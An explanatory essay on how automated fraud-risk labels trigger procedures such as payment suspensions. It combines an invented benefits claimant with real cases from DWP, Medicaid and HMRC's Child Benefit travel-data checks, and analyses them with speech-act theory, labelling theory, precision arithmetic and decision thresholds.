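# How Automated Classification Labels Set Organizational Procedures in Motion

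## From a score to a label to a procedure

Automated classification uses software to sort people, accounts, claims or documents into categories. Banks use it to find suspicious transfers, social media companies to find forbidden posts, police forces to rank places and people by risk, and welfare agencies to find claims that may be fraudulent. The category recorded for a case is its label. In many organizations, a label also starts a procedure, such as stopping a payment, closing an account or sending a letter with a deadline. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends on how often the system mislabels cases and on what procedures those labels start.

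### One claim, followed through

In an invented example, Colin Baird, a warehouse worker who has just lost his job, applies to a benefits agency for income support. The agency takes about forty facts from his form and its own records, including that he opened his bank account three weeks ago and that two other claimants share his address. (His landlord split the house into flats last year, but the form has no box for that.) A model trained on past claims uses these data to give his claim a score of 0.12. If the model's probabilities match actual outcomes, about 12 in 100 claims with this score are fraudulent. The agency has set a threshold of 0.10, based on how much each kind of mistake harms it, and labels any claim above the threshold "high fraud risk".

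That label looks odd next to the score, which implies an 88% chance that Baird is honest. His risk is "high" only compared with an ordinary claim at this agency, which has a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

Turning 0.12 into a category discards information. A claim scored at 0.95 gets the same label as Baird's, while one scored at 0.09 gets none, though it hardly differs from his. The label also omits the reasons for the score. A caseworker who knew that the shared address had raised the score might settle the matter with one call to the landlord, but a caseworker who sees only "high fraud risk" has to ask for everything. The same loss occurs in a real system, COMPAS, which estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Why Organization Matters in “Algorithmic Discrimination”* (Schwarting and Ulbricht, 2022) describes how COMPAS condenses about 137 weighted variables into a score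 from 1 to 10, then divides the scores into low (1 to 4), moderate (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Scores of 5 and 7 therefore get the same label, while the adjacent scores of 4 and 5 get different ones.

Some of this loss is useful. *The Ubiquity and Potency of Labeling in Organizations*, an article in organization theory, argues that labels can cue action because they condense complex and perhaps contradictory data. The drawback, it argues, is that the people labelled lose their individuality and colleagues come to treat the label as objective fact.

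A trigger rule then ties Baird's label to an action. If a claim is labelled "high fraud risk", the agency holds the payment and asks for evidence. Within seconds, it holds his first payment and writes to him for a tenancy agreement and three months of bank statements. His file now has the status "suspended: fraud risk", and other staff see this when he rings up, but not his score of 0.12. If a caseworker accepts his papers, the hold ends. If the caseworker refuses the claim, Baird can appeal against the refusal, but the people hearing the appeal don't need to ask whether 0.10 was a sensible threshold, or even know that there was one.

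The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar chain. Since May 2022 a model has scored requests for advances, which are early payments for people who can't wait for their first money from Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. As the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes, each request gets a probability of fraud or error, requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, payment pauses until the caseworker responds, and the outcome goes back into the model's data. DWP withholds even more information from the caseworker than Baird's agency does. According to the model's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the caseworker receives no risk rating and isn't told that a model made the referral, and control cases are mixed in with the high-risk ones. This is meant to keep the label from influencing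 the review. Claimants can appeal against the payment decision in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model.

An agency can completely change how it produces a label without changing the procedure that the label triggers. Baird's agency could replace its trained model with a language model that reads his written statement and returns a category, perhaps with no meaningful number behind it. Or it could use data matching, which compares records from two or more datasets and reports a match or a mismatch. The UK tax authority did this in its Child Benefit crackdown, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). The hold, the letter and the status on the file would be identical. DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which are checks on existing Universal Credit claims, may be about to change in this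 way. When the National Audit Office examined them in 2025, DWP selected the claims using simple business rules or at random. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to select claims, with staff still making all the decisions.

### Three ways a label leads to action

Sometimes software acts at once. In the process that the National Audit Office describes, it pauses a Universal Credit advance before any caseworker has formed a view. A person then decides whether to approve or decline the request, and DWP stresses that a person makes every payment decision.

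Other organizations have rules that oblige staff to act. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has a strict one for the clinics and other providers it pays. According to *Medicaid Payment Suspensions for Credible Allegations of Fraud*, from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), a state agency that determines there is a "credible allegation of fraud" must refer the case for investigation. It must also suspend some or all of the provider's payments unless it finds good cause not to. The allegation may come from an automated search, since the legal definition, which the Wisconsin Department of Health Services reproduces, lists "claims data mining" as a possible source alongside hotline complaints.

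The Medicaid rule's main safeguard is human judgement before the label is applied. A data-mining hit does not count as a credible allegation until the state has verified it and weighed the evidence case by case. This is necessary because some reports of fraud are mistaken or false, as the federal Medicaid agency acknowledged in guidance to states (CMS, 2011). After the label is applied, staff have only the good-cause exception. With DWP's advances, human judgement comes after both the label and the pause.

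The remaining route is habit. No rule tells staff to follow the label, but they do, because it is usually quicker and easier to defend. Schwarting and Ulbricht distinguish "conditional programs", rules of the form "if A, then B", from "purposive programs", which fix a goal and leave staff to choose the means. An automatic payment stop is conditional. They also count an arrangement as conditional if people systematically follow the software's recommendation, whatever their job description allows. Staff can also habitually give a label little weight. Formally, COMPAS is one piece of information among several, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider the score but need not. The ethnographic research that Schwarting and Ulbricht discuss found judges playing it down in their daily work. An organization's written rules are therefore a poor guide to how closely its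 actions follow its labels.

One procedure can also contain several triggers in a row. A Targeted Case Review begins with the label "selected for review", which implies no wrongdoing. An agent then asks for evidence, and claimants who don't send it within two weeks face suspension of their payments. So even a claim picked at random can end in a stopped payment, through a second label ("no response") that has nothing to do with fraud. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. The sample is small, but this is the first empirical study of the scheme, which will reach millions of people.

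### How many of the flags are wrong

Suppose that Baird's agency receives 100,000 claims a year and that 1% of them, 1,000 claims, are fraudulent. This share is the base rate. The model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, which sounds like a good system. It produces 900 true flags. It also flags 5% of 99,000 honest claims, and that makes 4,950 false positives, cases that receive a label they should not have. Of the 5,850 flagged claims, only 900 are fraudulent. The precision, meaning the share of labelled cases to which the label truly applies, is about 15%:

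precision = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

It's easy to confuse two figures here. The system flags 5% of honest claimants, but 85% of the claimants it flags are honest. Both are correct, and an agency that quotes only the first will give a very misleading picture of what a flag means. The arithmetic turns on the base rate, as the same detector shows when it runs on 100,000 claims with different amounts of fraud among them:

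| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 2.2% | 1,980 | 4,890 | 29% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The 2.2% row uses the current level of benefit fraud in Britain, according to a ministerial answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). DWP measures fraud by money, not by number of claims, so the figure only loosely matches the example. To reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate, the agency would have to cut its false flags from 5% of honest claims to about 0.9%.

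If a flag means "look at this claim", a precision of 15% is rather good. Reviewers find fraud in about one flagged claim in six or seven, compared with one in a hundred if they picked claims at random. The 4,950 honest claimants who are flagged lose some time and have to find documents. The National Audit Office counts this as a burden on the groups that DWP's model refers too often, but most people could tolerate it.

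If the flag means "stop payment", the same 5,850 labels cut off 4,950 honest households, between five and six for every fraudster. The harm depends on how long the stop lasts. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances model, found that when staff approved a flagged request, the money reached the claimant a median of one day later than for unflagged requests. Other stops have lasted much longer. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) reports that one member of parliament had heard from 29 constituents whose benefits DWP had suspended after flagging them as a high fraud risk. The longest of these suspensions had lasted 11 months. In the invented agency, a one-month stop would cost honest households more than 400 years of income in total, even though the classifier would be just as accurate as before.

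Real precision is often hard to find out. According to DWP's assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample. That ratio could mean a precision of 2.9% if the base rate were 1%, or about 22% if it were 7.5%. The 7.5% comes from the top of DWP's estimate for fraud and error on advances, £60 million out of £0.8 billion. It's a crude bound, since it counts money and covers only advances that DWP paid. Still, at either base rate, most flagged requests would be honest. DWP can't easily settle the matter. Its permanent secretary, Schofield (2025), told the committee's chair in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it has no formal programme for measuring the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent.

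The definition of the label also matters. Targeted Case Reviews found 20% of claims incorrect in 2024-25, while DWP's random sample for its annual statistics found 24%. DWP says the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. This may well explain why targeting found a lower rate than random selection, but it also means the two figures don't show how well the targeting works.

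A single precision figure can also hide large differences between groups. In DWP's assessment, the model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, and flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The model also flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals. Its flags were about as accurate for both groups, so false flags were also more than twice as common among non-UK nationals' requests.

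### Why organizations tie actions to labels

Volume is the main reason not to review every claim by hand, even with numbers like these. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. Before it had the model and its other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance, so all honest claimants went through the check that only some of them now face. In the National Audit Office's figures for Targeted Case Reviews, an agent completed 1.07 reviews a day in 2024-25. At that rate, over 220 working days a year, checking all 100,000 claims in the invented agency would take about 425 agents. Checking the 5,850 flagged claims would take about 25 agents, who would still see 90% of the fraud.

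The main argument for letting a label stop a payment before anyone has reviewed the case is speed. An advance normally goes out on the day of the request, so after a later check, DWP can only try to recover a debt, often from someone with little money to repay it. American officials reason similarly about Medicaid, and HHS OIG's *Challenges Appear to Limit States’ Use of Medicaid Payment Suspensions* describes suspension as a tool for stopping payments "as early as possible". The argument is weaker when the label is less precise or the review that follows is slower. For advances, the direct gains have been modest. According to Schofield's letter, the model led to about 7,000 rejected requests and savings of less than £5 million over three years, though he argues that DWP's controls as a whole prevented far larger losses.

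Equal treatment is another argument for trigger rules. Schwarting and Ulbricht describe rules as a "depersonalized authority". The same rule applies whoever is on duty, so a claimant's accent or a caseworker's mood should make no difference. This is an advantage over unguided discretion. But a trigger rule only guarantees equal treatment for equal scores, and the figures for older claimants show that honest people don't all have the same chance of a high score.

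Finally, labels leave an audit trail. DWP could discover the age disparities only because it had stored each flag with the caseworker's decision. It could hardly have recorded the private hunches of thousands of staff in the same way. But the trail helps only people who describe the system in the terms the department uses. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what proportion DWP had upheld. In a reply published by UK Parliament, the department said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures for the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review.

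## How a classification can create the fact it states

Suppose Colin Baird's agency renames its label, so that his file now reads "suspected fraud". Nobody at the agency had thought about him before the model ran, but recording this label makes him someone the agency suspects. It can't change whether he lied on his form, because he filled in the form before the label existed.

"Performativity" is the power of a statement, category or prediction to bring about or change what it describes. The word covers several mechanisms that people often confuse. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's entry *self-fulfilling prophecy* (2024), for instance, describes someone who turns to crime because of how others treat him after labeling him a "criminal". That example mixes a theory about predictions with one about stigma, and neither explains how Baird's payment came to be suspended.

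### Statuses that exist because someone declared them

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, pointed out that some sentences that look like reports actually perform an act. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against it is naming the ship. Austin called such sentences performative utterances. They are neither true nor false, but they can fail. The act succeeds only if there is an accepted procedure and the right people carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. Otherwise it "misfires" and is void. For example, if a stranger gets to the ship first and calls it the *Mr. Stalin*, that doesn't become its name. Insincerity doesn't void the act, so a promise made in bad faith is still a promise.

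In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975), Austin's student John Searle described a narrower class of utterances called "declarations", whose success guarantees that the world matches the words. If a company successfully appoints someone chairman, that person is chairman. Apart from a few special cases, such as defining a word, a declaration requires the speaker to hold a suitable position in an institution outside language, such as a church, a legal system or a state.

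In his later lecture *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle describes the usual form of such institutional facts as "X counts as Y in context C". Y is a status that carries rights and duties and exists only because people collectively accept it. In Baird's case, a claim that scores above 0.10 (X) counts as suspected fraud (Y) at this agency (C). That status permits the agency to hold his money and obliges him to produce bank statements, though nothing else about him has to change. The status may exist only in a database, as most money does. Searle notes that a bank balance is just a record on the bank's computers, and that changing the record changes the balance.

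The formula can also be applied to its own results. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract and the contract as a marriage. At the agency, a score counts as suspicion, suspicion counts as grounds for a hold, and silence after the deadline counts as grounds for closing the claim. Each step can follow the rules even if the suspicion was mistaken.

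Entries on a single file can therefore differ in what makes them true:

| Entry on Baird's file | What makes it true | Can making the entry make it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment suspended | The agency's decision or rule | Yes |
| Suspected fraud, as a status | The agency's rule for assigning the status | Yes |
| Suspected fraud, as a report | Somebody's actual grounds for thinking he lied | No |
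| Fraud established | A finding by someone with the power to make it | Yes, unless an appeal overturns it |
| Gave false information | What he wrote, and his circumstances at the time | No |

"Suspected fraud" appears twice because it can be read as a status or as a description of the evidence. The status is correct by definition once the score passes 0.10, but the description is poor, since there is an 88% chance that Baird is honest. A colleague who opens the file can easily mistake the status for a description of the evidence.

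The "fraud established" entry belongs to a mixed class that Searle calls representative declarations. An umpire who calls a player out makes a factual claim that may be wrong, but the player is out for the purposes of the game either way. Institutions need such rulings to end arguments so that the next step can begin. Austin made the same point about juries, whose guilty verdict makes someone a convicted felon even if it is wrong on the evidence. An official can therefore give Baird a fraud finding whether or not he lied.

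To correct a mistake, a person or a rule must withdraw the status, which stays in force even after evidence shows that the description behind it is false. If papers proving Baird's honesty are available on Monday but nobody opens them until Friday, he remains suspended in the meantime.

Philosophers call this body of work speech-act theory. It explains the suspension well but explains little about how a month without money affects Baird.

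### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), describes an invented bank that is solvent one morning in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is failing, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He adds that the error persists because the people who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right.

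Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy more strictly. Someone believes something and acts on it, and the action makes the belief true. At least some of those involved must also mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected how things already were. Because the belief must actually become true, a teacher who wrongly thinks a pupil has improved is showing confirmation bias instead.

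On this definition, "suspected fraud" can't fulfil itself for the claim Baird has already made, because he submitted the form before the label was applied. The rumour, by contrast, started while the bank's future was still undecided. But the label can still affect what Baird does later. Suppose he gets through the month by taking cash shifts at a warehouse and doesn't declare them. The agency finds out, and an investigator remarks that the model had flagged him early. If Baird would have stayed honest had his money arrived, this is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the full sense.

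Or suppose Baird misses the deadline because his landlord is slow to produce a tenancy agreement, and the agency closes his claim and counts it as fraud prevented. The agency has recorded Baird as a fraudster without making him one, so Biggs's definition excludes the case. The record may still do harm if the agency uses it to train its next model, and the mathematics of performative prediction describes this cycle.

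Merton also mentions the opposite pattern, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people change their behaviour in response to it. A real fraudster who gets the agency's letter may abandon the claim. The flag was right, but the agency never confirms fraud and may count the case as a false positive.

To tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from an accurate one, Biggs asks what would have happened if the belief had been different. In the classic experiment, researchers picked pupils at random, told teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared them with the rest at the end of the year. Merton relied on history instead. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on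 strike. Merton reports that the strikebreaking virtually disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers. This is fairly good evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, although Merton gives no figures and other things changed in those decades too.

### How people change under a label

Merton's mechanism can work on Baird even if he never learns why his payment stopped. The sociologist Howard Becker was more interested in what happens when other people know about the label. In *Outsiders* (1963), he distinguished breaking a rule from acquiring a public reputation for breaking it. Either can happen without the other, so his scheme includes both the falsely accused and secret offenders, which a fraud agency would call false positives and missed frauds.

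Becker argued that a public label can come to dominate how others see someone. Employers and acquaintances avoid the person, who loses honest ways of making a living and drifts towards people who live by other means. If only the payment software reads a "suspected fraud" label, Becker's theory predicts little beyond the effects of the lost income, but it predicts considerably more if the label reaches a prospective employer or a bank. The theory explains less about how fraud begins, since many people commit it before anyone has labelled them.

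The philosopher Ian Hacking added that the classification itself can change in response, which he called a looping effect. People learn how experts classify them, or feel it in how institutions treat them, and they adjust. Eventually the old description no longer fits and the experts revise it. His best-known example was multiple personality, where patients and diagnosis changed together over the years. Similarly, claimants who hear that new bank accounts attract suspicion might keep an old account open just for benefit claims. Honest and dishonest claimants would both do this, so account age would stop being a useful signal and the agency would have to look for another one.

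If the agency hides its criteria, it slows the loop Hacking describes. If it also hides the label from outsiders, it removes most of the audience Becker describes, but neither kind of secrecy stops the suspension.

### When the category disappears into the form

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines classifications of diseases, of nursing work and of race under apartheid. They argued that a classification becomes infrastructure once it is part of an organization's forms, databases and routines. Staff then use it without noticing that someone chose it, and whatever has no category becomes hard to record or act on.

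Baird's form had no box for a landlord who splits a house into flats. The caseworker's system may have a similar gap if she can choose "suspected fraud", "cleared" or "refused" but not "shared address explained, other checks continuing". She may then have to leave Baird under suspicion even if she understands his situation perfectly. Searle's formula describes the status she assigns but doesn't explain why a more accurate one would be missing.

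Ashforth and Humphrey's *The Ubiquity and Potency of Labeling in Organizations* proposes that a label becomes more established as people check their impressions against those of credible colleagues and people with power. An automated label could undermine this check. If three caseworkers read "suspected fraud" and each finds Baird a bit evasive on the phone, their agreement feels like three independent opinions, but all of them started from the same score. The article also proposes that people take on the emotional tone of their category, which would help explain a brusque phone call that no trigger rule requires. These are theoretical proposals about labels in organizations generally, so they don't indicate how large the effect of a fraud flag would be.

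### Whether software can declare anything

In the account so far, the agency gives Baird his status through its rules. But a model directly produces the label, and some philosophers doubt that machines can make declarations.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, observe that if an ordinary person declares "war on France", nothing changes in geopolitics, because the speaker lacks the authority. They argue that most performatives from conversational agents fail for the same reason, so such agents ought to avoid them "in most contexts". Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, report a stronger version of this argument, that declarations should not appear in the outputs of generative language systems at all, and describe such outputs as "wholly inappropriate". They add that these systems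 can't achieve some communicative goals because they are not human.

The original argument about performatives depends on the speaker having authority, which people can confer, rather than on the speaker being human. Austin allowed for this in the 1950s. He says that one castaway on a desert island can't give another orders unless the second has first in some way accepted the first as an authority. He also noted that a person can place a bet without speaking, by putting a coin into a totalisator, a betting machine.

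The agency confers authority in much the same way through its trigger rule. Officials with the power to suspend payments decide in advance that any claim scored above 0.10 counts as suspected fraud and that the agency will hold payment on it. When the model returns 0.12, it completes a declaration that those officials have already made. Baird's payment stops whether we say that the model makes a declaration or that it completes the agency's, and the choice between the two descriptions seems a matter of taste.

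A related proposal treats the machine as a proxy. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks in the shop, but the request and the responsibility are her father's. Williams and Bayne doubt that this works for chatbots, partly because it is often unclear whom a chatbot would be speaking for. With a fraud model this is usually clear, because an organization chose the threshold and wrote the rule.

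Another objection is that software has no beliefs. In Searle's scheme, ordinary declarations, such as a declaration of war, don't express a belief and so can't be lies, but a judge can lie in finding someone guilty because a verdict also makes a claim that the judge is supposed to believe. On that reasoning, an agency can hand suspensions to software fairly easily, but an automated finding of "fraud established" lacks the belief that a verdict normally expresses. The agency could still treat the finding as binding, and Baird would then have reason to complain that nobody had judged him guilty.

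The authority lent to a classification also has limits, which the lender sets. Medicaid's rules give no authority to an unverified data-mining hit, whereas DWP lets a score alone pause an advance. Courts can set limits too, and they have given similar computations different legal standing. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, contrasts a 2003 American ruling that treated Google's page rankings as protected opinion with a 2014 European ruling that treated search indexing as data processing and let people demand the removal of links.

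If the law gave Baird's agency no power to suspend him on a score alone, the suspension would be a misfire in Austin's sense, but he still wouldn't get his money that week. Austin noted that an act "without effect" can still have many consequences.

### The case that a label only informs

A sceptic can accept most of this and still think it is confused to say that labels create facts. "Suspected fraud" is a database entry, and it would stop nothing if the trigger rule were deleted. On this view, all the causal power lies in the rule and in the people who follow it. Beliefs have consequences when people act on them (Biggs calls this a truism), as when a weather forecast leads people to carry umbrellas, but nobody says that the forecast creates the umbrellas.

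A sceptic can also argue that when a label seems to come true, the simplest explanation is often that it was accurate. Some banks fail because they are insolvent, and some flagged claimants are caught because they committed fraud. The label may not even be the real reason for the action. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's account of racial discrimination in schooling, where Biggs suspects that the belief in Black inferiority mostly rationalized hatred and fear. An agency under pressure to cut spending might likewise hold doubtful payments regardless of its model's output. Saying that "the label" suspended Baird can also obscure the responsibility of the officials who chose 0.10 and skipped the phone call to his landlord.

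The moral worry is sound and consistent with Austin and Searle. A status exists because people set up and maintain the rule behind it, so those people are responsible for the status. The sceptic is also right that labelling someone "gave false information" cannot make it true.

But "only informs" poorly describes a label tied to a hold. DWP's flag pauses an advance even though the caseworker never sees it, so it can't work by informing the person who decides. The sceptic can correctly reply that the fault still lies with the rule. When a hold is fully automatic, the two sides agree about what happened and differ mainly over how to describe it.

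If a label only informs, its wording should make no difference to caseworkers who already have the same information and are free to choose what to do. To test this, suppose caseworkers receive identical files containing the score, the reasons for it and the model's precision. Half the files also carry the words "suspected fraud", the other half carry "document check", and no rule ties either phrase to an action. If caseworkers refuse more claims under "suspected fraud", the wording itself is influencing their decisions. A variation would be to tell caseworkers that a particular label was drawn at random. If labels only inform, caseworkers should ignore it completely, so any remaining effect would count against the sceptic who holds that view.

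An agency could also look at what happens after it clears someone. A flag that turns out to be wrong should stop affecting how the person is treated. If cleared claimants still face extra checks that comparable people who were never flagged don't, the old label is still affecting them, through either a rule or a habit. Interviews with staff could help show which.

To test whether the label and the hold change claimants' own behaviour, the agency can compare people just above and just below the threshold. People who score 0.099 and 0.101 are nearly alike, but only the second group loses its payments. The agency would have to check both groups equally hard afterwards, or it could find more fraud in one simply by looking there more. If undeclared work is then clearly more common just above the threshold, the label and the hold together have produced some of the fraud. To separate their effects,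 the agency would have to hold some payments without labelling anyone, or label some people without holding their payments. Even then, the comparison covers only claims near 0.10, so it can't show what a month's suspension does to someone who scored 0.95.

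## Fraud flags that stop payments before anyone checks

Baird's agency used the same threshold, 0.10, both to send a letter asking for documents and to hold his payment. A 12% chance of fraud could easily justify the letter without justifying the hold.

### How sure an agency needs to be

Suppose an agency can either act on a claim or leave it alone, and p is the probability that the claim is fraudulent. If it is fraudulent, acting brings a benefit B, such as money the agency would otherwise lose. If it isn't, acting does harm C, such as a missed rent payment. Counting inaction as zero, the average result of acting is pB − (1 − p)C. The agency should act when this is positive, so when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and the rule is:

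act when p > C ÷ (B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the units can be anything. The costs in the table below are invented. The last three columns give the average result of acting on a claim with a 12%, 70% or 97% chance of being fraudulent.

| Action | C | B | Act above | At 12% | At 70% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for documents | 1 | 9 | 10% | +0.2 | +6.0 | +8.7 |
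| Suspension | 3 | 2 | 60% | −2.4 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Penalty | 19 | 1 | 95% | −16.6 | −5.0 | +0.4 |

A letter takes an honest claimant an afternoon to answer and may uncover the whole fraud. A suspension can leave a household unable to pay its rent. Its extra benefit is fairly small, because the agency would stop paying a fraudster after the check anyway, so suspending early saves only the payments that would have gone out in the meantime. A penalty can ruin an innocent person, and its benefit is mostly deterrence, because the agency has usually stopped the payments by the time it imposes one.

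On these numbers, the agency should send Baird a letter without holding his payment, because its threshold is right for sending a letter but much too low for a hold.

Changing the threshold does not fix the problem with using a single label. If the agency raises the threshold to 60%, it loses a cheap and useful check on every claim between 10% and 60%. At 95%, it writes to hardly anyone. If the threshold stays at 10% and someone later ties penalties to the label, the agency will fine people who are almost certainly honest.

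The rule must be applied using the probability for each individual case. A batch of flags that averages 61% can contain hundreds of cases at 10%, and the average does not justify suspending those. The rule also doesn't specify whose harm to count. If an agency counts only its own costs, C is little more than postage and the threshold falls towards zero. An agency can easily miss harm that happens elsewhere, as when other offices acted on entries in the Dutch tax authority's fraud register.

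Suspending payments at a 10% chance of fraud makes sense only if a wrongful hold is at most one-ninth as bad as a rightful hold is good. An agency that does this has implicitly limited how bad it considers a month without income to be. Nobody can really put a number on that harm, but officials could at least be asked whether they believe it falls within the limit.

### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

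HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC used passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (June 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

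The Home Office used data matching, with no trained model or score. It compared a list of claimants with its travel records and sent back a list of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC says that staff, not software, then decided to suspend payments.

The records had known gaps. They came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. They also covered only flights at this stage, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry, or across the land border from Ireland, could appear never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data couldn't establish anyone's residency and were only a starting point for enquiries.

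HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped people who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining matched claimants and, at the same time, wrote to them asking for proof of residence.

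The matching was good at detecting ineligible claimants. HMRC confirmed 2,245 claimants as ineligible, who were about 1% of the sample but 54% of the matches it investigated. The comparable figure for the model at Baird's agency, where the base rate was similar, was 15%.

The rollout began in August 2025 with the payroll check moved from the start of the process to the end, as a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff had decided in May. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. No senior official owned the project, and nobody formally assessed how the change would affect claimants.

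Another change happened by accident. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered the previous five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. This made parents more likely to come under suspicion over an absence that ended before their child was born.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. As in the pilot, it suspended payments before contacting claimants. The letter announcing the suspension gave people a month to send evidence, and HMRC ended the claims of those who didn't reply. People who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with 73 questions.

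| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Northern Ireland had the worst results. According to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*, HMRC flagged 826 families there. It later confirmed at least 742 as eligible and 81 as ineligible, with three cases still open. HMRC stopped one mother's Child Benefit after she flew out of Belfast for a short holiday and came home through Dublin. It asked her for bank statements, letters from her child's school and hospital records.

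HMRC could have found the problem during its pilot. Dunton (2026) reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that a senior official, Jonathan Athow, told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Ireland cases, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But The Detail obtained figures showing an error rate of almost 80% for Northern Ireland families in the same pilot. If both figures are right, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the sample was large enough. Someone would have had to examine the Northern Ireland cases separately, and the national average did not show that this was necessary.

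### Why fewer matches held up

Moving the payroll check can't by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because the National Audit Office calculated both percentages from all the matches investigated, including those that a payroll check removed at either stage. But the move did change who lost money, and at least 5,327 families went without payments because HMRC suspended them before checking its own payroll records.

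HMRC's explanation is that it made eligibility easier to prove. Once the complaints began, it let claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. It also says the simplified payroll check it brought back was less robust than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. The National Audit Office agrees that letting claimants confirm residence by telephone probably lowered the standard of evidence, and warns that the two stages are hard to compare.

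If this accounts for the whole gap, HMRC cleared between 3,100 and 3,800 families who weren't entitled to the money, depending on how the open cases end. That's possible, but finding out would require rechecking a sample of the cleared claims. The accidental five-year window could also explain the gap, since older travel records give more opportunities for a mistake. So 38% is the share that HMRC confirmed, and the true share could be higher.

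The reinstatement figures also need care, because restoring a payment evidently did not mean that HMRC had decided the family was entitled to it. HMRC automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, after the late payroll check, and Dunton puts the total resumed by the end of December at 17,048. By April 2026, only 14,156 claimants had been confirmed as eligible or removed through payroll checks. If all of these counts are right, at least 2,892 families got their payments back but were later found ineligible or were still under investigation.

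HMRC took the pilot's results as support for suspending first, because 61% of the people it suspended turned out to be ineligible. By the formula, with 2,245 correct suspensions and 1,411 wrong ones, the policy did more good than harm if a wrongful suspension was less than about 1.6 times as bad as a rightful one was good, which is at least arguable. In the rollout, HMRC still suspended payments first but let the evidence for doing so get worse. With 9,010 correct suspensions and 14,156 wrong ones, a wrongful suspension had to be less than about 0.64 times as bad as a rightful one was good.

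### What waiting a month would have cost

Suspending payments first also saves less than it appears to. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. Based on the pilot, it had projected savings of £366 million over five years. HMRC would keep most of those savings if it wrote to claimants first, because stopping a payment a month later loses only one month's payment.

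At 2026-27 rates, a family with one child gets £27.05 a week, so an extra month costs about £117. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost roughly £1.1 million, or perhaps £1.5 million allowing for larger families, which is 2% to 3% of the estimated savings. The suspensions withheld more than that per month from families who were entitled to the money.

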